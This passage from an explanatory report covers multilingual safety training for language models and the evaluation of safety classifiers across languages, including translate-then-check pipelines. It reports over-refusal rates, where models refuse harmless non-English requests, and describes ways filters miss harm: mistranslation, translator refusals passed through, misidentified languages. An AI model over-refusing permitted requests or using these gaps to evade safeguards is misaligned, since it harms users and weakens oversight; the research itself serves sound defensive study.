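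The generator fills each template with harmful terms and then with harmless ones. For example, it can complete a question about how to make something at home with the name of a weapon or with "candles". Where they make sense, it also fills the gaps with local references from a "cultural card" for the language, which lists groups, organisations, historical events, public figures and sensitive topics.

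The judge checks the filled prompts too, and it accepted only about half of the harmless ones. Only 28% of the templates could take a local reference. The judge also sorts the harmless prompts into those a model can answer in full and those where a good answer should leave out some dangerous detail. The over-refusal tests count only the first kind, because refusing the second kind isn't clearly wrong.

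An early version of the judges sometimes reasoned that a prompt was harmful and then gave the opposite verdict. Neuwinger and colleagues now ask for a separate yes or no on each criterion and combine the answers with ordinary code. They also dropped an automatic grammar check after finding that most of the errors it flagged in German prompts were false alarms.

The training data comes from 2,000 of the 2,500 original prompts and the test data from the other 500, so no test prompt is a translation or paraphrase of a training prompt. For supervised fine-tuning, the team combined about 208,000 refusals of harmful requests with about 201,000 helpful answers to harmless ones, and added 1.85 million general examples. The harmless requests include 25,000 short, plain ones. Without them, nearly every short request in the safety data would have been paired with a refusal, and a model could have learned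 to refuse short requests in general.

DPO followed, using answers written by the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning had already made harmful answers rare, so few harmful prompts produced both the refusal and the harmful answer needed for a pair. For Apertus-8B, 91% of the 58,272 pairs came from harmless prompts, where the preferred answer was the helpful one, so this stage mostly taught the model when not to refuse.

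### More refusals, including unwanted ones

Neuwinger and colleagues trained four small open models and tested them in 60 languages on prompts built from HarmBench, which was not a source of training data. Each cell below shows the percentage before training, after fine-tuning and after DPO. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | GSM8K |
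|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

The two Apertus models improved on both safety measures. Olmo's attack success rate also fell, by about 19 percentage points, but its over-refusal rate rose by about 17. Its over-refusal rate in English stayed at about 10%, so the increase affected almost only people writing in other languages. Before the training, they were less likely than English speakers to have a harmless request refused, and afterwards they were about twice as likely.

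Some of these refusals may be justified, since speakers disputed many of the "harmless" labels, and others may be mild. When another judge counted only outright refusals in a sample of answers from Apertus-8B and Llama, most of the over-refusal added by fine-tuning disappeared, which suggests that many of the answers were hedged or partial. That check did not include Olmo, whose over-refusal increased the most.

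The measured change in over-refusal also depends on the test. Llama's over-refusal barely changed on the template prompts, from 4.5% to 5.3%, but it rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, a separate English benchmark. Neuwinger and colleagues' judge classified about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so a well-behaved model would refuse roughly that many. The original Llama's low score could mean it was answering prompts it should have refused.

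Llama also lost about 15 points on GSM8K and 8 on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. The team suspects the poor quality of its general training examples, which made up most of the data, so the refusal training may not have caused the loss. Developers who add multilingual safety data to a better general mix during their own training might see smaller losses.

The gains did extend to languages the models had not trained on. Of the 60 test languages, 16 were absent from the training data:

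| Model | Training languages, before and after | Absent languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

If the models had learned refusal separately in each language, the last column would hardly have changed. But the averages hide weak results in some languages. In Hausa, which was not in the training data, Apertus improved only from 11.1% to 6.9%. In Amharic, which was in the training data, Olmo's rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Olmo's rate may have been low at first because it knew too little Amharic to give a harmful answer, and the training may have taught it to answer in Amharic before it learned to refuse reliably.

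Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on RefusEU. It gave almost no harmful answers to MultiJail prompts in any of ten languages, including Thai, Bengali and Swahili, which are not in RefusEU. Their own Llama model averaged 0.9% harmful answers outside English. But RefusEU contains only harmful prompts, and the preferred answer is always a refusal. A model that had learned to refuse nearly everything would score just as well on MultiJail.

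### Learning from the model's own English answers

Producing good refusals in many languages costs money. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* that generating and translating the answers for their experiments cost about $650 for supervised fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference methods. Their own method needs translated requests but no answers.

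Wang and colleagues had found with XSafety that telling ChatGPT to think in English made its answers in other languages safer. Qin and colleagues rely on this effect to train a model to behave the same way without the instruction. They use two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student receives only a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Since the model's safety training works well in English, the teacher is more likely to refuse.

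Both copies assign a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's and leaves the teacher unchanged. In one version of the method, the student generates the text used for the comparison, and in the other, the teacher does.

A few tokens usually decide whether an answer is a refusal, so the method gives each token a weight:

w = (1 − u) × (1 − p)

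Here u is the teacher's uncertainty about the next token, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's most likely token. Suppose u is 0.1 and the teacher's most likely token begins a refusal. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the student gives it a probability of 0.95, the weight is only 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on positions where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's most likely token a low probability.

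Qin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on XSafety requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested it in ten languages. The average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not one of the four training languages, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%.

These rates count nonsensical and irrelevant answers as successful attacks. For Qwen3-8B in Swahili, the rate fell only from 94.9% to 63.8% with the teacher-written version, but 57.1 of those 63.8 points were nonsensical or irrelevant answers. The model had learned to reason safely in English about Swahili requests but still could not write a proper Swahili reply. The other 6.7 points were unsafe answers, so its final attack success rate would be about 7% by the definition used elsewhere in this report.

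The method's lead over ordinary preference training depends on the grader. On a second set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o scored Llama-3-8B at 1.2% after self-distillation and 4.4% after the best alternative. GPT-5.5 graded the same answers and scored the top two methods at 1.2% and 1.4%. The runner-up in that grading, a variant of DPO, lowered the model's accuracy on a multilingual exam from 48.2% to 22.9%, compared with 46.6% after self-distillation.

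When Qin and colleagues gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and the instruction, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate on MultiJail was 11.6% rather than 2.0%, and its exam accuracy fell sharply to 18.6%. They suspect that the student learned a shortcut from the supplied answer. The method is also limited by the teacher's own safety and the quality of the translations. A teacher that answers a harmful request in English cannot teach the student to refuse it in Bengali, and a bad translation can leave the teacher and student responding to different requests.

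### Training less than one percent of the model

Another way to limit the damage to other abilities is to change fewer weights. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of a model that produce refusals in both English and other languages, and trained only those.

They began with individual neurons, each a single number that a layer computes in an intermediate step. For each language, they selected neurons that contributed strongly to refusals and removed any that also mattered for ordinary answers. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if altering the first noticeably changed the second. They call the resulting chains safety pathways.

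Miao and colleagues tested whether the pathways matter by replacing the neurons' activations with their averages on harmless prompts. This raised the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B on translated AdvBench requests from 31.4% to 60.3%. Disabling only the pathways shared with English raised it to 52.7%, while disabling the same number of random pathways left it at 31.2%. This fits the evidence from activations that languages share much of their refusal mechanism.

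The team translated harmful English requests and their refusals into other languages for training, but updated only the weights belonging to the English pathways. These weights made up between 0.46% and 0.71% of each model. The average attack success rate on MultiJail in five languages fell from 34.9% to 4.6% for Llama and from 12.3% to 2.3% for Gemma-2-9B, and scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

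Choosing the right weights to train mattered far more for Qwen3-8B than for Llama. On a wider set of languages, training the selected pathways lowered Llama's MultiJail rate from 31.9% to 5.0%, and training random pathways of the same size lowered it to 9.0%. For Qwen3-8B, the selected pathways lowered the rate from 28.1% to 8.3%, but random ones lowered it only to 26.9%. For Gemma, a common method that trains a small set of added weights did as well as the pathways on MultiJail.

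Miao and colleagues also offer a simple account of when English examples help another language. Let g_E and g_S be the gradients of the refusal loss in English and Swahili, meaning the directions in which changing the shared weights would increase each loss fastest. After one small training step of size η, the Swahili loss changes by approximately

−η (g_E · g_S + α‖g_S‖²)

where α is the weight given to Swahili examples. With English examples only, α is zero, and Swahili improves only if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. If g_E is (2, 0) and g_S is (1, 3), the first term is 2, so English training helps a little. Adding Swahili examples with equal weight contributes another 10. If g_S is (−1, 3), the first term is −2, so English training alone makes Swahili worse, but Swahili examples more than make up for it.

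The experiments match this account. With English data only, Gemma's rate on MultiJail fell to 3.9%, close to the 2.3% it reached with data in all the languages. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 23.4% and 8.3%. English training appears to have left Qwen's MultiJail rate almost unchanged from a starting rate of 22.8%. The paper lists 22.8% as Qwen's starting rate on AdvBench and 15.2% as its starting rate on MultiJail, which would mean that English training made the model worse, but the model's results elsewhere in the paper suggest that the two figures were swapped.

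When one language at a time was left out of the training data, Gemma's MultiJail rate in the omitted language averaged 3.9%, down from 10.1%. Bengali had the highest rate when omitted, at 7.3%, down from 13.0%.

Over-refusal on XSTest changed little for Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen. XSTest is an English benchmark, so it can miss increases in other languages. On the template data, Olmo's over-refusal did not change in English but rose sevenfold across the other languages.

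### Harms that translation leaves out

A translated dataset trains a model to refuse the requests that people thought of when writing the English version. Translation changes the surrounding words, but the slurs and extremist groups mentioned are usually still the ones familiar to English speakers.

Neuwinger and colleagues give a German example. Olmo-3-7B refused five versions of a request for a message encouraging harassment, all with generic targets such as a football referee. It complied when the request named a real far-right movement and used that movement's insult for naturalised citizens. After training on MSafeTemp, it refused that version too.

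Using local references while keeping the rest of the wording the same changed which requests caused failures but did not increase the number of failures. When only one version of a request caused a failure, it was the local version about 45% of the time. A model that passes a translated test may therefore still fail on requests about local groups and events.

Training reduced these failures sharply, even in languages absent from the training data. In those languages, Apertus-8B's attack success rate on prompts with local references fell from 13.7% to 0.1%, and Llama's fell from 10.5% to 1.3%. The models could not have memorised these references from the safety data, so they must have learned something more general. But all the models trained on generic and local prompts together, so the results do not show how much the local prompts contributed.

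One language model wrote the cultural cards, another checked them, and the team reviewed by hand only those in a few languages it knew. Human raters gave the prompts an average score of 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit, but the study covered 11 languages, most with one or two raters. Each local prompt also keeps the harm category of its English original, even when the local reference makes the request more serious.

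A more basic limit is that every template starts as an English request. The method can adapt an English prompt to a Ukrainian or Swiss target, but it cannot produce a situation that is missing from the English prompts. RefusEU does not translate individual prompts, but its questions in all 12 languages come from the same list of crimes and attack styles. Krasnodębska and colleagues credit Aakanksha and colleagues with the first collection of adversarial prompts annotated by people in eight languages. That collection distinguished "global" harms from "local" ones. Such collections are much smaller than MSafeTemp, but native speakers can include dangers that an English list leaves out.

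## Safety classifiers across languages

A developer can improve or replace a safety classifier without changing the model it protects, unlike retraining the model to refuse in Swahili. But the classifier has to work in Swahili too, and it is usually trained on much less text than the model.

### One threshold for every language

A classifier gives each text a score, and the system blocks anything above the developer's threshold. Harmful text that scores too low gets through (missed harm), and harmless text that scores too high gets blocked (a false alarm). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through, and lowering it does the opposite.

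In this invented example, a classifier scores the same ten prompts 0.2 lower in language A than in English, and 0.2 higher in language B. Because the threshold is 0.5 in all three languages, these shifts change the numbers of false positives and false negatives.

| Language | Scores of harmful prompts | Scores of harmless prompts | Missed harm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78, 0.74, 0.68, 0.62, 0.46 | 0.55, 0.42, 0.36, 0.28, 0.24 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
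| A | 0.58, 0.54, 0.48, 0.42, 0.26 | 0.35, 0.22, 0.16, 0.08, 0.04 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| B | 0.98, 0.94, 0.88, 0.82, 0.66 | 0.75, 0.62, 0.56, 0.48, 0.44 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The AUROC is 0.96 in all three languages, because the harmful prompt has the higher score in 24 of the 25 pairs. A threshold of 0.3 in language A and 0.7 in language B would bring the errors back to the English level, but finding those values requires labelled examples in each language.

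Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured such a shift in an open toxicity classifier. Its typical score for harmless test sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 in both languages, it missed 54% of hateful sentences and flagged 42% of harmless ones in French, and it missed 25% and flagged 58% in Portuguese. Setting a separate threshold for each language would not have fixed this, because the classifier could barely distinguish hateful from harmless sentences in either one. Its AUROC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

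### Training on translated English

Labelled harmful prompts are scarce outside English, so developers translate English ones and copy the labels. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuardMix, and the rest come from real conversations between people and chatbots.

Copying the English labels to the translations seems to work reasonably well. Kumar and colleagues hired raters to judge 50 examples per language, both in English and in translation. The majority verdicts on the two versions had an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Individual raters agreed with one another much less, at 0.46, which means many of the labels are debatable even before translation.

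Testing is a bigger problem. PolyGuard's main benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, is a translation of the test portion of WildGuardMix. A classifier trained on the translated training portion has therefore already learned from the same kinds of prompts, in similar translated prose. To see how much the training data matters, Kumar and colleagues trained versions of the classifier on translations, on real conversations and on both. For the Qwen version with 7 billion parameters, the scores were:

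| Training data | PolyGuardPrompts (F1) | Other multilingual benchmarks (F1) | Unsafe text caught in a third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79% |
| Real conversations only | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26% |
| Both | 83.79 | 74.88 | 81.27% |

Training on translations gave scores about 20 points higher on PolyGuardPrompts than training on real conversations, but no advantage on the other benchmarks. The exception was the smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, which did better with translations on every benchmark. Some of the 20 points may be due to subject matter, since the real conversations contained more sexual content and fewer questions about crime. A classifier's score on translated prompts can still be a poor guide to how it handles what people actually write. The 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard caught only 46% of toxic Thai tweets in one collection, although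 Thai is one of its 17 languages. It may have missed some of them because it is meant to detect harmful requests, not rude tweets.

Translated training data can also teach a classifier false associations. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier whose training data at first included translations of only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated each harmful prompt together with a harmless one on the same topic, so that language no longer predicted the label.

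The developers had more trouble with the rarest languages. One translation model refused in Swahili, and a filter that looked for English refusals let the refusal into the training data as a harmless prompt. In a trial with Amharic, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 accurate translations. They turned off that check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so the languages where translation is least reliable got less checking than the others.

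### Languages claimed and languages tested

The number of languages advertised for a classifier can be the number in its own training data or the number its underlying model was trained on. Neither number shows that anyone has measured the classifier's errors in every one of those languages.

| Classifier | Safety training | Claimed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 17 languages | 17 | All 17 on PolyGuardPrompts, 11 by Sabadin and colleagues |
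| Qwen3Guard | Multilingual, much of it translated | 119 | 11 by Sabadin and colleagues |
| CREST | 13 languages | 100 | 24 in its main tests |
| HaloGuard | English and 46 others | 46 | English and 16 others |

The gap is widest for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and for CREST. To build CREST, Bansal and Mishra (2025) translated the MultiJail prompts into 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R, a multilingual model that turns text into lists of numbers. They averaged the results for each language and used the averages to group the languages into eight clusters. They then trained the classifier on translated examples in one or two languages from each cluster, expecting the training to carry over to the cluster's other languages.

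The classifier sometimes worked well in languages it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on Hindi had an F1 score of 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly higher than the 85.6 of a version trained on Sindhi. Bansal and Mishra also tested the full classifier in 11 languages that they call low-resource and left out of training. The larger of its two versions had average scores ranging from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, compared with 86.3 in English. Their grouping is unusual because it counts Thai as low-resource and Swahili as high-resource.

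The F1 scores make CREST look more even across languages than it may be. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful prompts that get flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Some of the benchmarks, including HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms are impossible and precision is always 1. JailbreakBench is more informative because it pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones. A classifier that flagged all 200 would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 66.7. CREST's larger version scored 78.1 in English and 68.6 in Thai. If Bansal and Mishra used both halves of the benchmark, the Thai score is only 1.9 points higher than a classifier would get by flagging everything.

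All of those tests used machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, an untranslated dataset, CREST's larger version scored only 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this weaker result shows the limits of relying on translated data.

HaloGuard is the only one of the four whose developers give both kinds of error for different groups of languages. These are the results for its two sizes, 0.8 and 4 billion parameters:

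| Languages | False alarms, 0.8B | Missed harm, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Missed harm, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* labels the last two rows "Indic" and "Southeast Asian". However, its overall averages match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, which include only one language from each of those groups. The results therefore don't measure performance in Bengali, Tamil, Vietnamese or Indonesian, although HaloGuard's training covered all four. Its training also covered seven African languages, none of which were in the test.

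Measured on the same prompts, the false-alarm rate is 22.1% in English and close to that or lower in most other languages. The paper concludes that every other group does much worse than English, but it compares them with an English rate of 4.3% that comes from different benchmarks. Hindi and Thai do much worse even on the same prompts. The smaller HaloGuard blocked about two thirds of the harmless prompts in those languages and also missed more harmful ones than in English. Changing the threshold would not be enough to fix this, because a shift in scores would have raised one error rate and lowered the other.

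HaloGuard's developers attribute the false alarms to a shortage of harmful examples in the training data for these language groups. But harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indic data and only 25.4% of the data for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which had far fewer false alarms. The average F1 of 86.1 across all 17 languages hides the problem because ten of them are European. The F1 for Hindi was 66.2.

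### Hate without slurs

Sabadin and colleagues tested PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard on sentences that native-speaking experts had written or checked in 11 languages. Some sentences were implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Others were harmless but looked like hate, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Each language had about 140 hateful sentences and at least 418 harmless ones.

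| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard missed less hate than Qwen3Guard-8B but flagged most of the harmless sentences in every language. AUROC is a fairer way to compare the two because it doesn't depend on their thresholds. In English, it was 0.84 for Qwen3Guard-8B and 0.87 for PolyGuard. For both classifiers, it was 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54, close to chance, in Hindi.

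The Arabic and Hindi sentences were not unusually hard for people. Sabadin and colleagues measured native speakers' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences they labelled correctly. It was 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi. French was the only language in which all three guard models came close to or beat the native speakers, who had labelled 55% of the harmless French sentences as hateful.

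A larger model widened the gap between languages. Going from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised AUROC only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and left it at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average for the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

The errors also affect some groups more than others. Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters online, and both classifiers protected them least. Yet Hindi had the lowest false-alarm rate of all 11 languages, so a report on false alarms alone would have made Hindi speakers look the best treated. People who answer hate speech risk being silenced, since the small Qwen3Guard flagged about two thirds of the sentences that quoted or referred to hate in order to oppose it. In English, it also flagged 52% of the sentences in which members of a group used a reclaimed slur.

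PolyGuard fails Arabic speakers by missing a lot of hate, as Sabadin and colleagues argue. The gap in missed hate between languages was larger than chance would explain, even without Hindi. Their claim that PolyGuard also flags harmless text most often in Arabic does not hold up, because the highest and lowest false-alarm rates across languages differed by 12.3 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6.

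Developers built these guard models to screen requests to chatbots, so hate speech is outside their main task. The hateful sentences in each language also came from only about 20 templates. Sabadin and colleagues are affiliated with Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour in conversations. They argue that systems should classify messages by what they do rather than by which words they contain, but they do not test such a system.

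### Tests in African languages

None of those 11 languages is low-resource. The best evidence for languages with much less data comes from *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested guard models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Twi and Wolof. A language model wrote prompts about local situations, half of them harmful. Native speakers labelled the prompts and corrected the machine translations, which gave about 1,000 test prompts per language.

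Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53% or lower in the African languages. This F1 averages over both labels, so random guessing would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the others tended to flag harmless ones. A general-purpose model adapted to African languages did much better, with an F1 of 90.6%. Most of the closed commercial models also did much better than the guard models. Understanding the language seems to have mattered more than specialised safety training.

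Azime and colleagues also found false alarms by accident when they asked commercial models to grade other models' answers and counted how often the request failed or the system blocked it. With harmful prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to give a grade 5.2% of the time in English and 36.3% in the African languages. With harmless prompts, Claude Fable 5 failed 3.4% of the time in English and 10.8% in the African languages. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed in either. The counts do not distinguish blocks by a separate classifier from refusals by the model, but they show that using a low-resource language can increase blocking as well as reduce it.

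In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers can judge a chatbot's answers. They started with difficult questions from 155 African experts, including doctors, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5 wrote rules for answering each question, and other models wrote conversations in which the chatbot followed or broke them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into ten African languages. The F1 scores of five guard models were:

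| Guard model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

If half of the conversations break a rule, as the design suggests, flagging every one would give an F1 of about 67. PolyGuard's scores were steady across languages but below that level even in English, and CultureGuard's fell to about that level in the African languages. Abdullahi and colleagues report that CultureGuard missed the most violations in English, so its lower F1 in the African languages must come from more false alarms. However, both classifiers are designed to apply fixed categories of harm, not rules written for each conversation.

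Translating the conversations lowered gpt-oss-safeguard-120B's score by about 14 points, and translating the rules as well lowered it by another 30. Eleven of the 15 models tested did worse with translated rules. A developer who can write the rules in English should probably keep them in English. Bad translation may account for some of the difference, since Google Translate did much worse on the rules than on the conversations in several languages.

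Native speakers checked only a sample of these translations, in four of the ten languages. The researchers discarded poor translations and dropped Tumbuka because almost none of its translations were usable. Tests built this way tend to leave out the languages where classifiers are likely to do worst.

### When the model knows more languages than its guard

*PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, lists eight languages that Meta's Llama Guard supports: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The model that Llama Guard protects may understand dozens more. Wei and colleagues warned about this mismatch, where a safety mechanism is less capable than the model it protects.

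A safety classifier still produces a score for text in a language it does not support, with no indication that the score is unreliable. NeMoGuard flagged almost none of the violations in the African conversations, so a developer relying on it would have seen little sign that there were any. Developers can avoid this by detecting the language first and handling unsupported languages differently, for example by sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer who speaks the language or by translating the text into English before checking it.

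Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check both prompts and answers. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, a language model generates the training examples from a written "constitution" that sets out what is allowed and what is forbidden. HaloGuard uses the same approach for prompts. Anthropic has not released its classifiers' weights, so outside researchers cannot compare their scores across languages, as Sabadin and colleagues did with open models. HaloGuard's results in Hindi and Thai show that generating examples from a constitution does not by itself make a classifier reliable in every language, but they do not measure how reliable Anthropic's classifiers are.

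Checking answers as well as prompts can catch more harmful exchanges, because a user can disguise a request as fiction but a useful answer to it must still contain the harmful information. Suppose a classifier misses 40% of harmful prompts in some language and 40% of the harmful answers to them. If the misses are independent, only 16% get past both checks. If both checks miss the same exchanges, for example because the classifier doesn't understand the language, 40% still get through. Using both checks can also block more harmless exchanges, up to 20% if each check wrongly blocks 10%.

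The second check helps most when the classifier handles the language of the answer better than the language of the prompt. This happens when a model replies in English to a question in Slovak, or when an attacker asks for an English answer to avoid translating it. But judging answers is not easy even in supported languages. On PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard's F1 was 87.1 for harmful prompts and 74.1 for harmful answers.

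## Translating requests into English before checking them

When a safety classifier doesn't support the language of a request, a developer can translate the request into English before the classifier checks it. The classifier then works in the language it handles best, but the result also depends on how accurate the translation is.

### From the user's language to English and back

Software identifies the language of the request, and a translator produces an English version. A check then runs on that version, and if the request passes, the user gets an answer in their own language. The check can be done by an English safety classifier or by the model itself. When the model does the checking, the developer gives it the English version and blocks the original request if it refuses.

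Some systems would use the English version only for the check and let the model answer the original request. Others would have the model answer the English version and translate the answer back. The choice matters most when the translation is wrong. Suppose a translator turns a Swahili request for help with a theft into a question about shopping. The classifier passes the translation in both systems. A model that receives the original Swahili may help with the theft, while one that receives the English version gives shopping advice, which doesn't help the attacker.

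Using the translation to answer the request as well as to check it is safer in this respect, but every answer then depends on two translations. It also makes some tasks impossible, such as correcting the mistakes in a Swahili letter, because the model would see only an English version without them.

Relying on the model to refuse the translated request makes sense only if the model refuses harmful requests more reliably in English. Neuwinger et al. and Zhang et al. found that Llama-3.3-70B and the Grok models do not. With such models, a developer could block a request if the model refuses either the original or the translation, but this would also block more harmless requests.

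### Comparisons with multilingual classifiers

The broadest direct comparison, Meta's *Translate, then Detect* (Bell et al., 2025), tested ways of finding toxic comments in 17 languages, using real comments that people had labelled. It covered eight open classifiers and several translators, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and NLLB, a model built for translation. The table shows the best AUROC for each approach in seven of the languages. The first two columns are for classifiers run on the original text.

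| Language | Trained on other kinds of text | Trained on similar text | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Translation beat classifiers trained on other kinds of text in 13 of 16 languages. Four of those wins, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, mean little because both approaches scored below chance. The comments in all four languages came from one dataset, so its labels may explain the low scores. Of the ten languages where at least one approach beat chance, translation did better in nine.

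The comparison also somewhat favoured translation, because Bell and colleagues picked the best combination for each language after seeing the results, and translation offered more combinations. When they used the same classifier with and without translation, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. Compared with classifiers trained on similar text, it did better in only three of seven.

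Translation helped more in languages with plenty of online text and good translators, so it tends to help least where the safety gap is widest. Lemofouet and colleagues overstate the result when they summarise the study as showing that translation beats multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. In those languages, translation's clearest advantage was over Llama 3.1 8B judging the comments in their original language.

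In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) present a complete pipeline for 132 languages. They suspected that existing translators had been trained on little harmful text, so they trained a small translator on translations of such text. They then tested the pipeline on 500 chatbot answers, in English and in translation. These answers are closer to chatbot requests than toxic comments are, and the test measured what share of harmless texts the pipeline blocked, which AUROC doesn't show. In English, the pipeline missed 4% of the harmful texts and blocked 1% of the harmless ones. In the other languages, it missed 35% and blocked 23%.

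X-Guard did about as well overall as Llama Guard 3, which reads the original text. Across the seven languages other than English that Llama Guard supports, X-Guard's average accuracy was 77.8% and Llama Guard's was 79.3%. X-Guard was more accurate in Hindi (85.0% against 72.8%), Thai, German and Portuguese, but less accurate in French (70.4% against 87.2%), Spanish and Italian. French is one of the easiest languages to translate into English, so X-Guard's small translator is a more likely cause of the poor French result than the method of translating before checking. The test labels came from a panel of AI models whose judgements X-Guard had also trained on, which probably gave it an advantage.

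### How translation errors limit detection

Suppose 10% of harmful requests lose their harmful sense in translation. The English classifier catches 95% of the rest and passes all the garbled ones. The pipeline then catches

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

or about 86% of harmful requests. Even a perfect classifier would catch only 90%, because the other 10% look harmless by the time it receives them.

X-Guard caught 96% of harmful texts in English and 65% in other languages. If the whole drop comes from errors made before the text reaches the classifier, at most 68% of the harmful non-English texts (0.65 / 0.96) still had their harmful meaning when they reached it. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures.

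Translation can also make a harmless request look harmful. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests in English, and translation gives 3% of harmless requests a harmful meaning. If the classifier flags 95% of those, the false-alarm rate rises to 0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95, or 7.7%. Having the model answer the translated request as well doesn't prevent these errors, because the request is blocked either way.

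A translator that is a language model may refuse to translate harmful text. If the software treats the refusal as the translation, the classifier receives a harmless English sentence and lets the request through. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on translation examples, which made it refuse less often in every language. Detection improved in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of data. A developer could instead treat a refusal as a warning sign, but that would block harmless requests the translator wrongly refused.

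### Mixed languages, missing languages and slang

X-Guard sends any text it identifies as English straight to the classifier. If it mistakes another language for English, the classifier gets the text untranslated. Short messages and languages typed in an unusual script, such as Hindi in Latin letters, seem especially likely to cause this mistake. X-Guard's results do not separate these mistakes from translation errors.

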